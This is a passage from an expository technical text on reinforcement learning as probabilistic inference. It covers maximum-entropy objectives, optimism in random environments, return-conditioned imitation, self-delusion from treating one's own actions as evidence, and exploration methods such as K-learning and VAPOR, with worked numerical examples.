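Because log q(τ) is a sum of the terms log π(aₜ|sₜ), its average is minus the total entropy of the policy at the states along the way. Multiplying through by β and rearranging gives

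E[R(τ)] + β E[∑ H(π(·|sₜ))] = β log Z − β KL(q(τ)||p(τ | success))

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so any policy change that lowers the divergence raises the left-hand side, which is expected reward plus β times entropy. Maximising that sum is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. An unrestricted policy can match the target exactly, and the objective then equals β log Z, the soft value of the starting state. For the walker at β = 1, the expected reward is −3.51 and the entropy is 0.95, which add up to β log Z = −2.56.

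As β goes to zero, the entropy term vanishes and the problem becomes ordinary control. At β = 0.25 the walker's expected reward is already −3.02, against a best possible −3. If two routes tied for the highest reward, though, each would keep half the probability however small β became. The split affects the objective unless β is exactly zero, when it becomes plain reward maximisation.

The entropy in this objective covers the whole future, so an agent may accept a lower reward now to reach a state where it can later act more randomly without losing much reward. Many reinforcement learning programs only raise the policy's entropy in the states the agent visits, without steering it towards states that allow more entropy. Levine notes that the full objective is easier to implement, by subtracting β log π(a|s) from the reward at each step and then using an ordinary algorithm. Soft Q-learning,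 also in this family, instead replaces the hard maximum in the standard Q-learning update with the soft maximum.

All of this requires each action to have only one possible result, because in a random environment conditioning on success would also change the probabilities of events the agent can't control.

### Keeping several solutions

In the block-stacking task of Kappen and colleagues, a program has to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four positions, one block and one position at a time. Going left is as good as going right, and the computed policy gives both directions equal probability on the first move, whereas a conventional planner would have to choose one.

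Levine describes a robot version by Haarnoja and colleagues, in which a four-legged robot earns reward for speed in any direction. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy that runs in one arbitrary direction, whereas the optimal maximum-entropy policy runs in all directions with equal probability. The maximum-entropy policy is a better starting point for later training on a specific direction because it already includes running in roughly that direction. Haarnoja and colleagues also found that adding the Q-functions of two such policies gives a usable approximation, with bounded error, for a task that combines both rewards.

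Spare solutions also help when the usual one stops working. Suppose the lane from the park closes and the walker keeps his old policy. About 36% of his walks avoid the lane anyway at β = 1, compared with fewer than 2% at β = 0.25.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021) tested this in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* with a simulated robot arm that pushes a puck to a goal. They trained the arm on an empty table and then added an obstacle. A policy from standard reinforcement learning always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often got round it. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst possible shift of the hole. Both policies nearly always succeeded when the shift was small. Only the maximum-entropy policy still worked at 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither worked at larger shifts.

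Eysenbach and Levine tested whether adding random noise to a standard policy would give the same benefit, using a navigation task with penalised zones. The noise did get the policy round a new obstacle, but only by sending it into the penalised zones as well. The maximum-entropy policy was nearly deterministic close to those zones and became more random once it had passed them.

They also proved two robustness theorems. One concerns errors in the reward: for a suitable set of altered reward functions, the maximum-entropy objective equals the policy's expected reward under the worst of them. A single choice at β = 1 shows why. Let an adversary replace the reward r with any r̃ that satisfies

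∑ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ exp(ε)

where ε is the adversary's budget. The most damaging choice is r̃(a) = r(a) − log π(a) − ε, which takes the most from the actions that the policy uses most. The policy's expected reward then falls by ε − H(π). With a budget of 1, the adversary can take almost the full 1 from a policy that always does the same thing, but only 0.31 from one that splits evenly between two actions. Entropy works like insurance here: the more evenly a policy spreads its choices, the less the adversary can take from each of them.

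The other theorem covers changes in how the world responds to actions, and its conditions are much stricter. The rewards must be positive, and the theorem guarantees that the agent will do well on a reward r in a changed world only if it trains on a more pessimistic reward instead of r itself. That reward is (log r)/T plus the entropy of the next state, where T is the number of steps. The entropy term can be ignored if every state is equally noisy, but otherwise computing it requires a good model of the environment.

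In both theory and experiment, the protection depends on a high temperature. Eysenbach and Levine show that the set of covered disturbances is at least as large as the policy's entropy. When they knocked the puck sideways mid-run, only the policy with the largest entropy bonus withstood the bigger shoves. They warn that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust to the disturbance sets normally used in robust control, which differ from theirs. The pusher experiment is good evidence that having alternative routes helps when one fails, but the theorem about changed worlds is too narrow to guarantee this in general.

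### The price of staying random

At β = 1 the walker climbs the hill on about 3% of mornings, even though he knows exactly how bad it is. On average he gets half a unit less reward than he would on the best route. Such losses grow with the number of bad options. Suppose one action is best and 1,000 others are each worse by 5. At β = 1, each bad action is only e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0067 times as likely as the best one, but together they are 6.7 times as likely, so the agent chooses a bad action 87% of the time.

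One remedy is to compute the soft policy and then always take its most probable action. Kappen and colleagues did this in their examples, breaking ties at random. This removes most of the bad actions, but also most of the alternatives that the method was supposed to keep. The most probable action also isn't always the best one. Suppose the only route through the park has a total reward of −3, while each of the two routes over the bridge has a total of −3.5. At β = 1, the park gets a weight of e⁻³ = 0.050 and the bridge gets 2e⁻³·⁵ = 0.060. The agent therefore takes the bridge, even though the park route is better, because the weights of the two bridge routes are added together.

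Temperature can therefore change the whole plan, as well as how precisely the agent carries it out. Kappen and colleagues showed this with a version of the stag hunt, a game about cooperation, in which two hunters move on a small grid with a hare in each corner and a stag in the middle. A hare is worth 2 and one hunter can catch it alone, while the stag is worth 10 but needs both hunters. The passive behaviour is a random walk, and departures from it are heavily penalised at high temperatures. At a temperature of 10, each hunter goes for a hare, and at 0.1 they cooperate to catch the stag. In larger versions with up to ten hunters, the strategy changes abruptly near a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature just to make the hunting more varied could stop the hunters from cooperating.

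### Counting useless actions

The soft value has a stranger side effect. Imagine a room with 100 buttons that do nothing, so that every Q is 0. At β = 1 its soft value is

V = log(100 × e⁰) = log 100 ≈ 4.6

A second room has one button, which gives a reward of 4, so its soft value is log e⁴ = 4. An agent choosing between the rooms prefers the useless buttons because there are more of them. The bonus is also added at every step, so ten steps among the useless buttons would have a soft value of 46. At temperature β, the useless room has a soft value of 4.6β, so the agent prefers the second room once β is below about 0.87. But at any positive temperature, the agent would still prefer a room with enough useless buttons.

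The trouble started when the derivation dropped the action prior p(a|s). That was harmless as long as every state had the same number of actions, but these rooms have 100 and one. Keeping the prior gives the form that Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) set out in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, with a reference policy π₀ whose probabilities sum to one:

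V(s) = β log ∑ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

With a uniform π₀, the room of useless buttons has a value of log(100 × 0.01) = 0 and the other room still has a value of 4. The objective changes from reward plus β times entropy to reward minus β KL(π||π₀). Adding β log π₀(a|s) to the reward in Levine's version has the same effect. Todorov's and Kappen's formulations avoid the problem because their passive dynamics already serve as π₀.

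A normalised prior can also err in the opposite direction. Add 99 useless buttons to the room with the good one. An agent that can see which button is good loses nothing, but with a uniform π₀ at β = 1 the value of the room falls from 4 to

log((e⁴ + 99)/100) ≈ 0.43

The penalty arises because finding the good button now means departing far from random pressing. At β = 0.1 the value rises back to 3.54. The formula gives sensible results only if the reference policy is sensible, and a uniform policy depends on how the designer divided behaviour into actions. If someone splits one action into ten identical copies, the copies should share its original probability. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses an explicit default policy as its reference, and the best policy is then the default multiplied by exp(V(s′)/β) and rescaled.

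### Is the exponential arbitrary?

Levine concedes that setting the probability of success to exp(reward) can seem peculiar and arbitrary at first. Most obviously, a positive reward would give a probability above one. If rewards have an upper limit, subtracting it from every reward fixes this, and doesn't change the policy when all trajectories have the same length. *Weber–Fechner law in temporal difference learning derived from control as inference* makes this kind of subtraction inside the exponent. One can also drop the optimality variable and treat exp(r/β) as a weight that needn't be a probability, as Ziebart did.

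A more serious question is why the function should be an exponential rather than, say, a square. Suppose that success at each step depends on that step's reward through some function f, and that trajectories with the same total reward should have the same overall probability of success. For two steps this requires

f(r₁) f(r₂) = f(r₁ + r₂)

up to a constant factor, and among continuous positive functions only exponentials satisfy it. Once rewards add and success probabilities multiply, the only freedom left is the temperature.

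Rosas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without an optimality variable. They consider an agent that applies an increasing function u to its total reward, takes the average, and applies the inverse of u. To plan one step at a time, the agent must get the same answer whether it adds a known reward before or after these steps. Among curved functions, only the exponential family meets this condition. Plain averaging also meets it, as the limiting case in which the curvature disappears.

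Both arguments assume that the agent judges success step by step. A designer who judges whole trajectories can define success in more ways, as Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) show in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*. They note that the cross-entropy method, a common planning algorithm, corresponds to counting a trajectory as a success only if its total reward exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of −4.5, the walker would take the lane and market routes half the time each and never take the other two. That may well suit someone who wants variety among acceptable options and no bad ones.

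The exponential follows from additive rewards and stepwise success, but the designer still has to choose the temperature, β. Doubling every reward doesn't change how a reward maximiser behaves, but under control as inference it has the same effect on the policy as halving β. The designer therefore has to get the sizes of the rewards right as well as their order, because a difference of 0.69β in total reward makes one trajectory twice as likely as another.

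## Random environments: telling luck from control

A man who caught his train probably took a quick route. If he had to cross a busy road, he probably also got green lights. Catching the train is evidence of both, but he can choose only the route. An agent that plans by assuming it will succeed also assumes any luck it would need to succeed.

The environments so far gave each action one certain result, which left no luck to assume.

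### The optimistic backup

In a random environment, the backward message has to average over the states that might come next:

m(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/β) × ∑ p(s′|s, a) m(s′)

Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log E[exp(V(s′)/β)]

where E averages over next states. At β = 1 this is r + log E[exp V], whereas the ordinary Bellman equation has r + E[V]. Levine describes the exponential version as optimistic, because one very good next state can dominate the average even if it is improbable and the likelier ones are terrible. The log-average is never below the plain average, and the two agree only when every possible next state has the same value.

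Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 0 or a gamble that pays +5 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise. On average the gamble loses 4. At β = 1, exact inference values it at

log(0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁻⁵) = log(14.841 + 0.006) ≈ 2.7

and the agent takes it with probability 14.85/(14.85 + 1), or 94%. Conditioning on success has also changed the odds of the gamble itself, from a 10% chance of winning to 14.841/14.847, or 99.96%.

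Ordinary expected-reward maximisation avoids this mistake by weighting each outcome by its real probability. The gamble is then worth −4, so the agent always declines it.

Lowering the temperature β made the walker nearly optimal, but here it makes the agent's choices worse. At any β below about 2.28 the agent prefers the gamble, and as β approaches zero it gambles every time, because the log-average approaches the best possible outcome. Raising β lowers the value of the gamble towards −4 but also makes the agent choose more randomly, so it gambles at least 37.5% of the time at every temperature.

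Levine explains the error as an assumption that the agent has some control over the dynamics and pays a penalty for using it. An identity makes this exact:

β log E[exp(V/β)] = max over p′ of { E′[V] − β KL(p′||p) }

Here p is the true distribution of next states, p′ is any alternative, and E′ is the average under p′. In the example, the agent plans as if it could raise its chance of winning from 10% to 99.96% by accepting a penalty of 2.30. It expects almost 5 from the gamble, and subtracting the penalty leaves 2.7.

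### Holding the dynamics fixed

The repair is to let inference change the policy but not the world. It restricts the search to trajectory distributions q(τ) that an agent could actually produce, which multiply the policy's action probabilities by the world's real transition probabilities. The target contains the same factors for the world:

p(τ | success) = p(s₁) ∏ p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) × exp(R(τ)/β) / Z

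These factors cancel in the ratio of q to the target, so minimising the reverse KL again maximises expected reward plus β times the policy's entropy, except that the averages now include real chance events. At the last step the best policy is proportional to exp(r/β). One step earlier, each action is worth its own reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to. Continuing backwards gives

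Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

where V is the same soft value as before. At β = 1 the gamble is now worth −4, and the agent takes it with probability e⁻⁴/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 2%.

| | Exact inference | Dynamics held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the gamble | 2.7 | −4 |
| Assumed chance of winning | 99.96% | 10% |
| Probability of gambling | 94% | 2% |
| Actual average reward | −3.75 | −0.07 |

Levine identifies this as structured variational inference, which approximates a posterior with distributions of a prescribed form. The agent therefore no longer computes the posterior itself. In a deterministic environment the divergence from the target could reach zero, but here the best policy still leaves a KL divergence of about 2.74, because no policy can make the gamble win as often as the target requires. The objective is only a lower bound on the log-probability of success, and the exact message-passing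 calculation no longer yields the policy. Levine calls this departure from standard probabilistic modelling a bit unsatisfying.

Later work examines whether a different kind of inference would make the patch unnecessary. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual types of inference differ only in which entropy terms their objectives include, and that planning needs its own combination, which leaves out the entropy of the policy. The paper's objective has a risk parameter λ, which plays the role of 1/β. As λ goes to zero, the objective becomes expected reward, and the policy need not become random because the objective doesn't reward random actions. In control as inference, β sets both how risk-seeking and how random the policy is, which is why no temperature worked in the gambler example. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational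 Inference* (2026) also lists optimistic inference as a known problem and describes an entropy correction that turns the objective into expected reward.

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) instead has the agent infer a policy. It weights each deterministic policy by exp(J), where J is the policy's expected reward, then samples one and follows it. Because J is already an average over chance outcomes, this agent also gambles only 2% of the time.

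Tolpin's method, inference over policies, differs from the repaired version, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, when an agent can return to the same state. In one of his examples, stopping gives a reward of 1, while waiting gives none and usually leads back to the same choice. Inference over policies chooses to stop 73% of the time, however likely the return is. If waiting leads back with probability 0.9, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning stops only 22% of the time at each visit. Holding the dynamics fixed removes the optimism, but the agent still receives another entropy bonus each time it returns.

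### Imitating lucky winners

The repair also depends on minimising the reverse KL. If we keep the dynamics fixed but minimise the forward KL from the target to q, the best policy gives each action its posterior probability given success, so the agent again gambles 94% of the time.

This affects real systems, because training a model to predict the actions in successful trajectories minimises a forward KL of this kind. A decision transformer, introduced in 2021, learns to predict the next action from the situation and the total reward the trajectory went on to earn. To use it, someone specifies a high total reward and has the model generate actions. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that in random environments this favours actions whose returns have a high upper tail over actions with a high expected return.

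Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions, which the training data contain equally often. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third never pays exactly 1. Among trajectories that earned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took the gamble. A model that imitates them averages

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

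and more data can't help, because the model has learned the proportions correctly. What it never sees, once it conditions on a reward of 1, is the gamble losing.

Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if conditioning on the goal doesn't change the probabilities of the environment's responses. Their method, ESPER, looks for such goals in three stages. It first learns to cluster trajectories so that knowing the cluster doesn't help a second network predict what the environment will do next. It then computes the average reward in each cluster, and finally trains a policy to act given that average instead of the reward from a single trajectory.

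They tested ESPER on the gamble, on Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and on a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048. They compared it with other methods, including conservative Q-learning, which estimates expected future reward. The table gives each method's best average score, out of a possible 1.

| Task | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
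| Gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The decision transformer's Connect Four score is uncertain, since the paper's discussion puts it at no more than 0.2. The 2048 result is clearer. Increasing the data from 5% to 100% of 5 million frames didn't improve the decision transformer, but it brought ESPER's results closer to the target scores. Conservative Q-learning solved the gamble, as the theory predicts, but it played Connect Four badly, so handling luck correctly doesn't guarantee good play. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results vary with the training settings and the clusters it learns.

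*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) proposes a similar fix, which conditions the policy only on what the agent can control. The method guarantees that the policy achieves the outcome it was conditioned on, and it beat ordinary return conditioning in highly random environments. It still can't combine the good parts of different mediocre trajectories.

### When conditioning on success is safe

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that the problem in these results comes from how success is defined. He proves that if success is a yes-or-no event and the agent imitates the successful actions exactly, its chance of success never falls, even in a random environment. In the example of Paster and colleagues, the imitator raises its chance of earning exactly 1 from 50% to 83%, but earning exactly 1 was not the real goal.

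The same goes for the agent that gambled 94% of the time. With success probabilities proportional to exp(reward), gambling is about 15 times as likely to succeed as playing safe. Russo's alternative is to rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and let each trajectory succeed with probability equal to its rescaled reward. Then +5 becomes 1, 0 becomes 0.5 and −5 becomes 0, so the gamble succeeds 10% of the time and the safe choice 50%. Starting from an even split, conditioning on success gives the gamble a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. The probability of success is now linear in expected reward, so the rare win no longer outweighs the frequent losses.

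The drawback is slow progress. Russo proves that the relative improvement at each state equals the variance of the actions' success probabilities divided by the square of their mean. If two equally used actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, one round raises the success rate from 0.5 to only 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain.

A common way to speed this up is to count a trajectory as a success only if its reward exceeds a threshold. Russo tried this in a simulation with 100 options, one of which reliably gave a reward of about 0.9, while the rest averaged 0.5 but often gave rewards near 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds worked much better than the linear rule because the reliable option exceeded them more often than the others did. When the threshold was too high, the method shifted towards volatile options and did worse than the policy it started from.

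In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, repeated goal-conditioned training in a finite environment comes close to optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic. Around one random environment, however, arbitrarily small changes in the transition probabilities seem to make the agent's success rate jump.

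Generating a single text is deterministic in this sense, so Russo finds no gap in that case between imitating successful texts and producing them. A conversation is different because the model doesn't control the other person's replies.

### Taking one's own actions as evidence

Even a model that imitates an expert without conditioning on a goal can mistake its own choices for evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained only on the expert's choices and their results learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize.

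The error is to treat an intervention as an observation. Observing the expert's action is evidence about whatever the expert knew. An action that the model chooses without that knowledge carries no such evidence, and the notation do(a) marks an action set in this way. If θ is the hidden fact and o is the result, the two updates are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a|θ) P(o|θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o|θ, a)

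The intervention drops the factor P(a|θ), so the agent learns only from what its action brings about.

Ortega and colleagues also tried a slot-machine problem with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. Its probability that arm 3 is best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If it treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, the probability rises to 33% despite the failure. Models that made this error were run three times for 20 rounds. They settled on the best arm in one run and mostly pulled a wrong arm in the other two. Models that treated their actions as interventions ended up mainly on the best arm in all three of their runs. These six runs are only an illustration, but the probabilities above don't depend on them.

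Ortega and colleagues explain that ordinary reinforcement learning also avoids this error, because it treats an action as an input that selects the distribution of outcomes rather than as a random event to be explained. They add that goal conditioning produces the same delusion, because an agent that picks its own goal and then conditions on reaching it gains false information about the hidden state of the world.

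The proposed remedy, counterfactual teaching, lets the model's own action determine what happens next while an expert shows what it would have done. Training then raises the probability the model assigns to the expert's action. The expert must be available throughout training. Learning the right behaviour from recordings alone was still an open problem, and more recordings don't solve it, because none of them contain the hidden facts behind the expert's choices.

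For a language model, the hidden fact might be who wrote a research paper. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a model that guesses "Maxwell", reads the guess as part of the text, and continues as though the authorship were settled. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a related effect, that a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. Prompting models to check their work didn't fully remove the effect. Showing Gemma 3 12B less of its history helped considerably, though only because the task didn't depend on older steps. The experiment shows that a model's own output can lead to further errors, but it doesn't establish that the model was drawing false inferences about a hidden fact.

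Douglas and colleagues describe another error, which concerns the agent's own future actions. In their card game, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, and starting with hearts wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next. Random players who start with diamonds win only a quarter of the time, because they usually choose hearts later. A model that imitates random players who won therefore starts with hearts two times in three, even though it would always complete the three diamonds if it started with one.

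They propose correcting both errors by retraining the model on the results of its own actions. In the card game, the model's odds of starting with diamonds double each time it is trained to imitate its own wins. They prove that repeated rounds converge to an optimal policy in any finite problem with a yes-or-no reward, provided the starting policy gives every action some probability. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the average score of a model playing first from 0.71 to 0.83.

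A padlock experiment gave a more mixed result. The model learned from experts who knew a 15-switch code whose last five switches changed every game. Retraining made the model's predictions of whether the lock would open much more realistic. The divergence between those predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

Repeated retraining also moves the agent towards reward maximisation. In a one-step problem, an action's probability after k rounds is proportional to its starting probability times its success rate to the power k. The first round gives a posterior, in which every action that sometimes works keeps some probability. Many rounds put almost all the probability on the actions with the highest success rate, which a reward maximiser would choose from the start.

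## Unknown environments: what the inferred policy leaves out

The gambler in the earlier examples knew the odds. An agent that is still learning has to weigh the action that looks best so far against unfamiliar ones that may be better. Trying an unfamiliar action may bring less reward, but the agent can use what it learns in every later choice.

### One unknown action

In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) test control as inference on a very small problem. An agent chooses repeatedly among N actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and N − 2 others always give slightly less, say 0.999. The last gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent initially considers these equally likely. Trying it once reveals which, but if the reward is −2, the agent receives 3 less than it would have from the action that gives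 1.

If N = 100 and the temperature is 1, the unknown action has a weight of e⁰ = 1 in the soft policy, because its expected reward is 0, and each of the 99 known actions has a weight of about e. The agent therefore tries the unknown action with probability 1/(1 + 99e), or 0.4%, which is about once in 270 rounds. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent tries it about once in 2 million rounds. Even an infinitely high temperature, which makes every choice random, raises the probability to only 1%.

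The trouble comes from two different meanings of "the probability that an action is optimal". The first is the agent's real uncertainty given its data, under which the unknown action and the action that pays 1 each have a 50% chance of being the best, and the other 98 have none. The second is the quantity that control as inference constructs by exponentiating expected reward. At a temperature of 1, this is 0.4% for the unknown action, about 1% for the action that pays 1, and 98.6% for the other 98 combined.

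The constructed probability depends only on the average reward under the agent's beliefs. An action known to give a reward of 0 gets the same weight as one that gives +2 or −2 with equal chance, although only the second is worth investigating. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept such probabilities as dummy variables for deriving an algorithm, but they object to calling the result a posterior over which action is optimal.

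They compare agents by regret, the total reward an agent loses relative to one that knew the truth from the start, averaged over the two cases. The Bayes-optimal agent, which plans for both information and reward, tries the unknown action at once. Its regret is 0 if the action yields +2 and 3 if it yields −2, so 1.5 on average. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, draws one possible world from the agent's beliefs and takes the best action in that world. Here, the agent in effect tosses a coin each round until it tries the unknown action. If the action yields +2, the agent waits one round on average, for an average regret of 1. If it yields −2, the regret is 3, so the average over both cases is 2.

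| Agent | Chance of trying the unknown action in round one (N = 100) | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 100% | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 50% | 2 |
| K-learning | 92% | at most 2.2 |
| Soft Q-learning, temperature 1 | 0.4% | grows with N |

In this problem, soft Q-learning at temperature β is expected to take about N × exp(1/β) rounds to find the +2. The wait is therefore proportional to N at a fixed temperature, and it grows exponentially in 1/β as the temperature falls. A higher temperature shortens the wait, but the agent then wastes more rounds on inferior actions after it has found the +2. O'Donoghue and colleagues instead say that soft Q-learning's regret grows linearly with N at the best temperature and typically exponentially otherwise.

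Practical methods all approximate the Bayes-optimal agent, which would be the obvious choice if anyone could compute it. Computing it exactly requires considering every sequence of future actions and observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks.

### DeepSea

Exploration is harder when information lies many steps away. Osband and colleagues designed DeepSea, a test in which the agent starts at the top left of a square grid and falls one row per step, moving either left or right. Moving right incurs a small penalty, while moving left is free of any penalty. The only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, which the agent reaches only by moving right at every step.

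With 20 moves, an agent that picks directions at random reaches the reward about once in a million episodes. A soft policy does slightly worse until it first finds the reward, because until then it has learned only that moving right is penalised.

O'Donoghue and colleagues ran soft Q-learning, K-learning and Thompson sampling on grids of increasing size. Learning time grew slowly enough for K-learning and Thompson sampling to solve large grids, but not for soft Q-learning. The same was true when small neural networks replaced the tables of values. In a wider set of tests, soft Q-learning also did worse on some basic tasks with many actions. O'Donoghue and colleagues think this happened because the temperature they had tuned for DeepSea made the agent too random elsewhere.

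### K-learning: optimism about ignorance

*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) introduces K-learning. The method reuses β log E[exp(X/β)], the optimistic value of an uncertain quantity X that made the gambler count on winning, but applies it only to what the agent doesn't know, not to chance events. O'Donoghue illustrates the difference with a biased coin. More flips narrow down the bias, but the next flip stays as random as before. Optimism about the bias leads the agent to try the coin, and the data then correct that optimism, whereas an agent that is optimistic about the flip itself repeats the mistake for ever.

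If the agent's belief about an average reward is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²/n, where n is the number of times it has tried the action, the optimistic value works out as

μ + σ²/(2βn)

The second term is a bonus for ignorance, and it shrinks as n grows. K-learning adds it to the reward in the soft Bellman equations:

K(s, a) = E[r(s, a)] + σ²/(2βn(s, a)) + E[V(s′)]

Here V is the usual soft value, computed from K instead of Q, and the agent chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(K/β). The average over next states is an ordinary one, so the agent doesn't assume lucky transitions, and a larger σ accounts for its uncertainty about the transitions. As *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) points out, uncertainty now propagates between states along with expected value. In DeepSea, the bonus for an unvisited corner passes back up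 the grid and makes the first step to the right look worthwhile.

The bonus isn't enough without the right temperature. In the problem with 100 actions, the unknown action has an optimistic value of 1.33 at β = 1, and the agent still tries it only 1.4% of the time. O'Donoghue's argument for choosing β begins with the fact that V is never below the expected value of the best policy. For a single choice, it follows that

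expected regret per round ≤ average bonus + β × entropy of the policy

A low temperature inflates the bonus, and a high one inflates the entropy term. One solution is to lower β on a fixed schedule, roughly as 1/√t, where t is the round. With 100 actions and σ = 1, β falls from 2.3 in the first round to 0.07 in the ten-thousandth. The bonus is then proportional to √t/n, so it keeps growing for a neglected action until the agent tries that action again.

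Alternatively, the agent can choose the β that makes V smallest each round. In the problem with 100 actions, this β is about 0.13. The unknown action is then worth 1.91, and the agent tries it 92% of the time. O'Donoghue and colleagues report 94% at a temperature of about 0.1. After trying it once, the agent has nothing left to learn, so the best β is zero and the agent always takes the best action.

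For repeated single choices among A actions, O'Donoghue proves that K-learning's total regret over T rounds is at most 2σ√(T A log A (1 + log T)), so the regret per round tends to zero as T grows. Without the bonus, K-learning is soft Q-learning, which has no such guarantee.

### Why the direction of the divergence matters

O'Donoghue and colleagues use the forward KL to measure how closely K-learning matches the agent's real uncertainty about which action is best. The target is the real probability that each action is optimal. The more usual reverse KL would allow a policy to leave out part of the target, and an agent that ignores an action that might be best gets no data that could correct the mistake.

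In the bandit problem, an agent that always takes the action paying 1 has a reverse KL of only log 2, about 0.69, because that action has a 50% chance of being best. But the agent never tries the other action that could be best, so it never learns what that action pays, and its forward KL is infinite. K-learning occasionally takes actions that can't be best, so its reverse KL is infinite, but its forward KL is finite.

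O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that

KL(real probabilities||K-learning policy) ≤ (V − E[V*])/β

where E[V*] is the expected value of acting optimally once the truth is known. This rules out ignoring an action that might be best, but it doesn't make the two distributions similar. With 100 actions, K-learning's forward KL is about 2.9, against 4.4 for the soft policy at β = 1, and it gives the action paying 1 less than 0.1% where the real probability is 50%. The soft policy's forward KL is finite too, since it gives every action some probability. The regret bound is therefore much the better argument for K-learning.

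### VAPOR

A further problem appears when the agent must take several uncertain steps in a row. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) describes a chain of L states that ends in a reward of +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each step gives a tiny negative reward, and the agent can leave at any state without penalty. At every state, continuing has a 50% probability of being the best action. But an agent that samples a new action from these probabilities at each state will usually leave early, and it needs on the order of 2ᴸ episodes to reach the end.

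Its behaviour makes no sense under either belief, since it should go all the way if the reward is +1 and never start if it is −1. Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore use the probability that the optimal policy would visit a given state and take a given action there. Under this method, an agent that has taken one step along the chain always continues, because that step was right only if the reward is +1. It reaches the end in two episodes on average. Thompson sampling does equally well if it keeps the same sampled world for the whole episode, and on average its visits match these probabilities exactly.

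The probabilities are usually too hard to compute, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with a method called VAPOR. Let λ(s, a) be the probability that the agent visits state s and takes action a. VAPOR chooses the λ that maximises

∑ λ(s, a) [E[r(s, a)] + σ(s, a) √(−2 log λ(s, a))]

where σ(s, a) measures the agent's uncertainty about the reward. The square root comes from a bound on how much the agent's estimate of a reward could rise if it learned that the optimal policy uses that action. The less likely this was beforehand, the more the estimate can rise.

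This is equivalent to giving every state and action its own temperature, which K-learning doesn't do. An action with a known reward has σ = 0 and gets no bonus for randomness. In the problem with 100 actions, setting σ = 2 for the unknown action gives it a probability of 44%, the action with reward 1 a probability of 56%, and the 98 hopeless actions a probability of zero. Adding more hopeless actions doesn't change these probabilities, and the average regret is about 2.1.

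With S states, A actions, episodes of L steps and T steps in total, VAPOR's expected regret is at most of order L√(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Tarbouriech and colleagues note that this matches the best known bounds for K-learning and Thompson sampling and is within a factor of √L of the theoretical minimum. The proof assumes bounded, independent average rewards and a particular kind of prior over transitions between states.

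In DeepSea, VAPOR learned faster than K-learning and Thompson sampling as the grid grew. Solving for λ exactly takes a lot of computation in large environments, so for 57 Atari games Tarbouriech and colleagues used an approximate version that estimates uncertainty with a set of neural networks. It reached a standard agent's best median score in about half as many frames as that agent needed, and the best median score of an agent with a fixed entropy bonus in about two-thirds as many. These results are encouraging, but the regret bound doesn't cover neural networks.

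### Whose fault is it?

Ordinary reward maximisers often explore just as badly. A common approach is to take the action with the highest estimated reward and occasionally pick one at random. If the agent picks at random 10% of the time, it tries the unknown action among 100 once in 1,000 rounds on average, which is less often than the soft policy does at a temperature of 1. O'Donoghue and colleagues say that most methods of this kind have the same fault.

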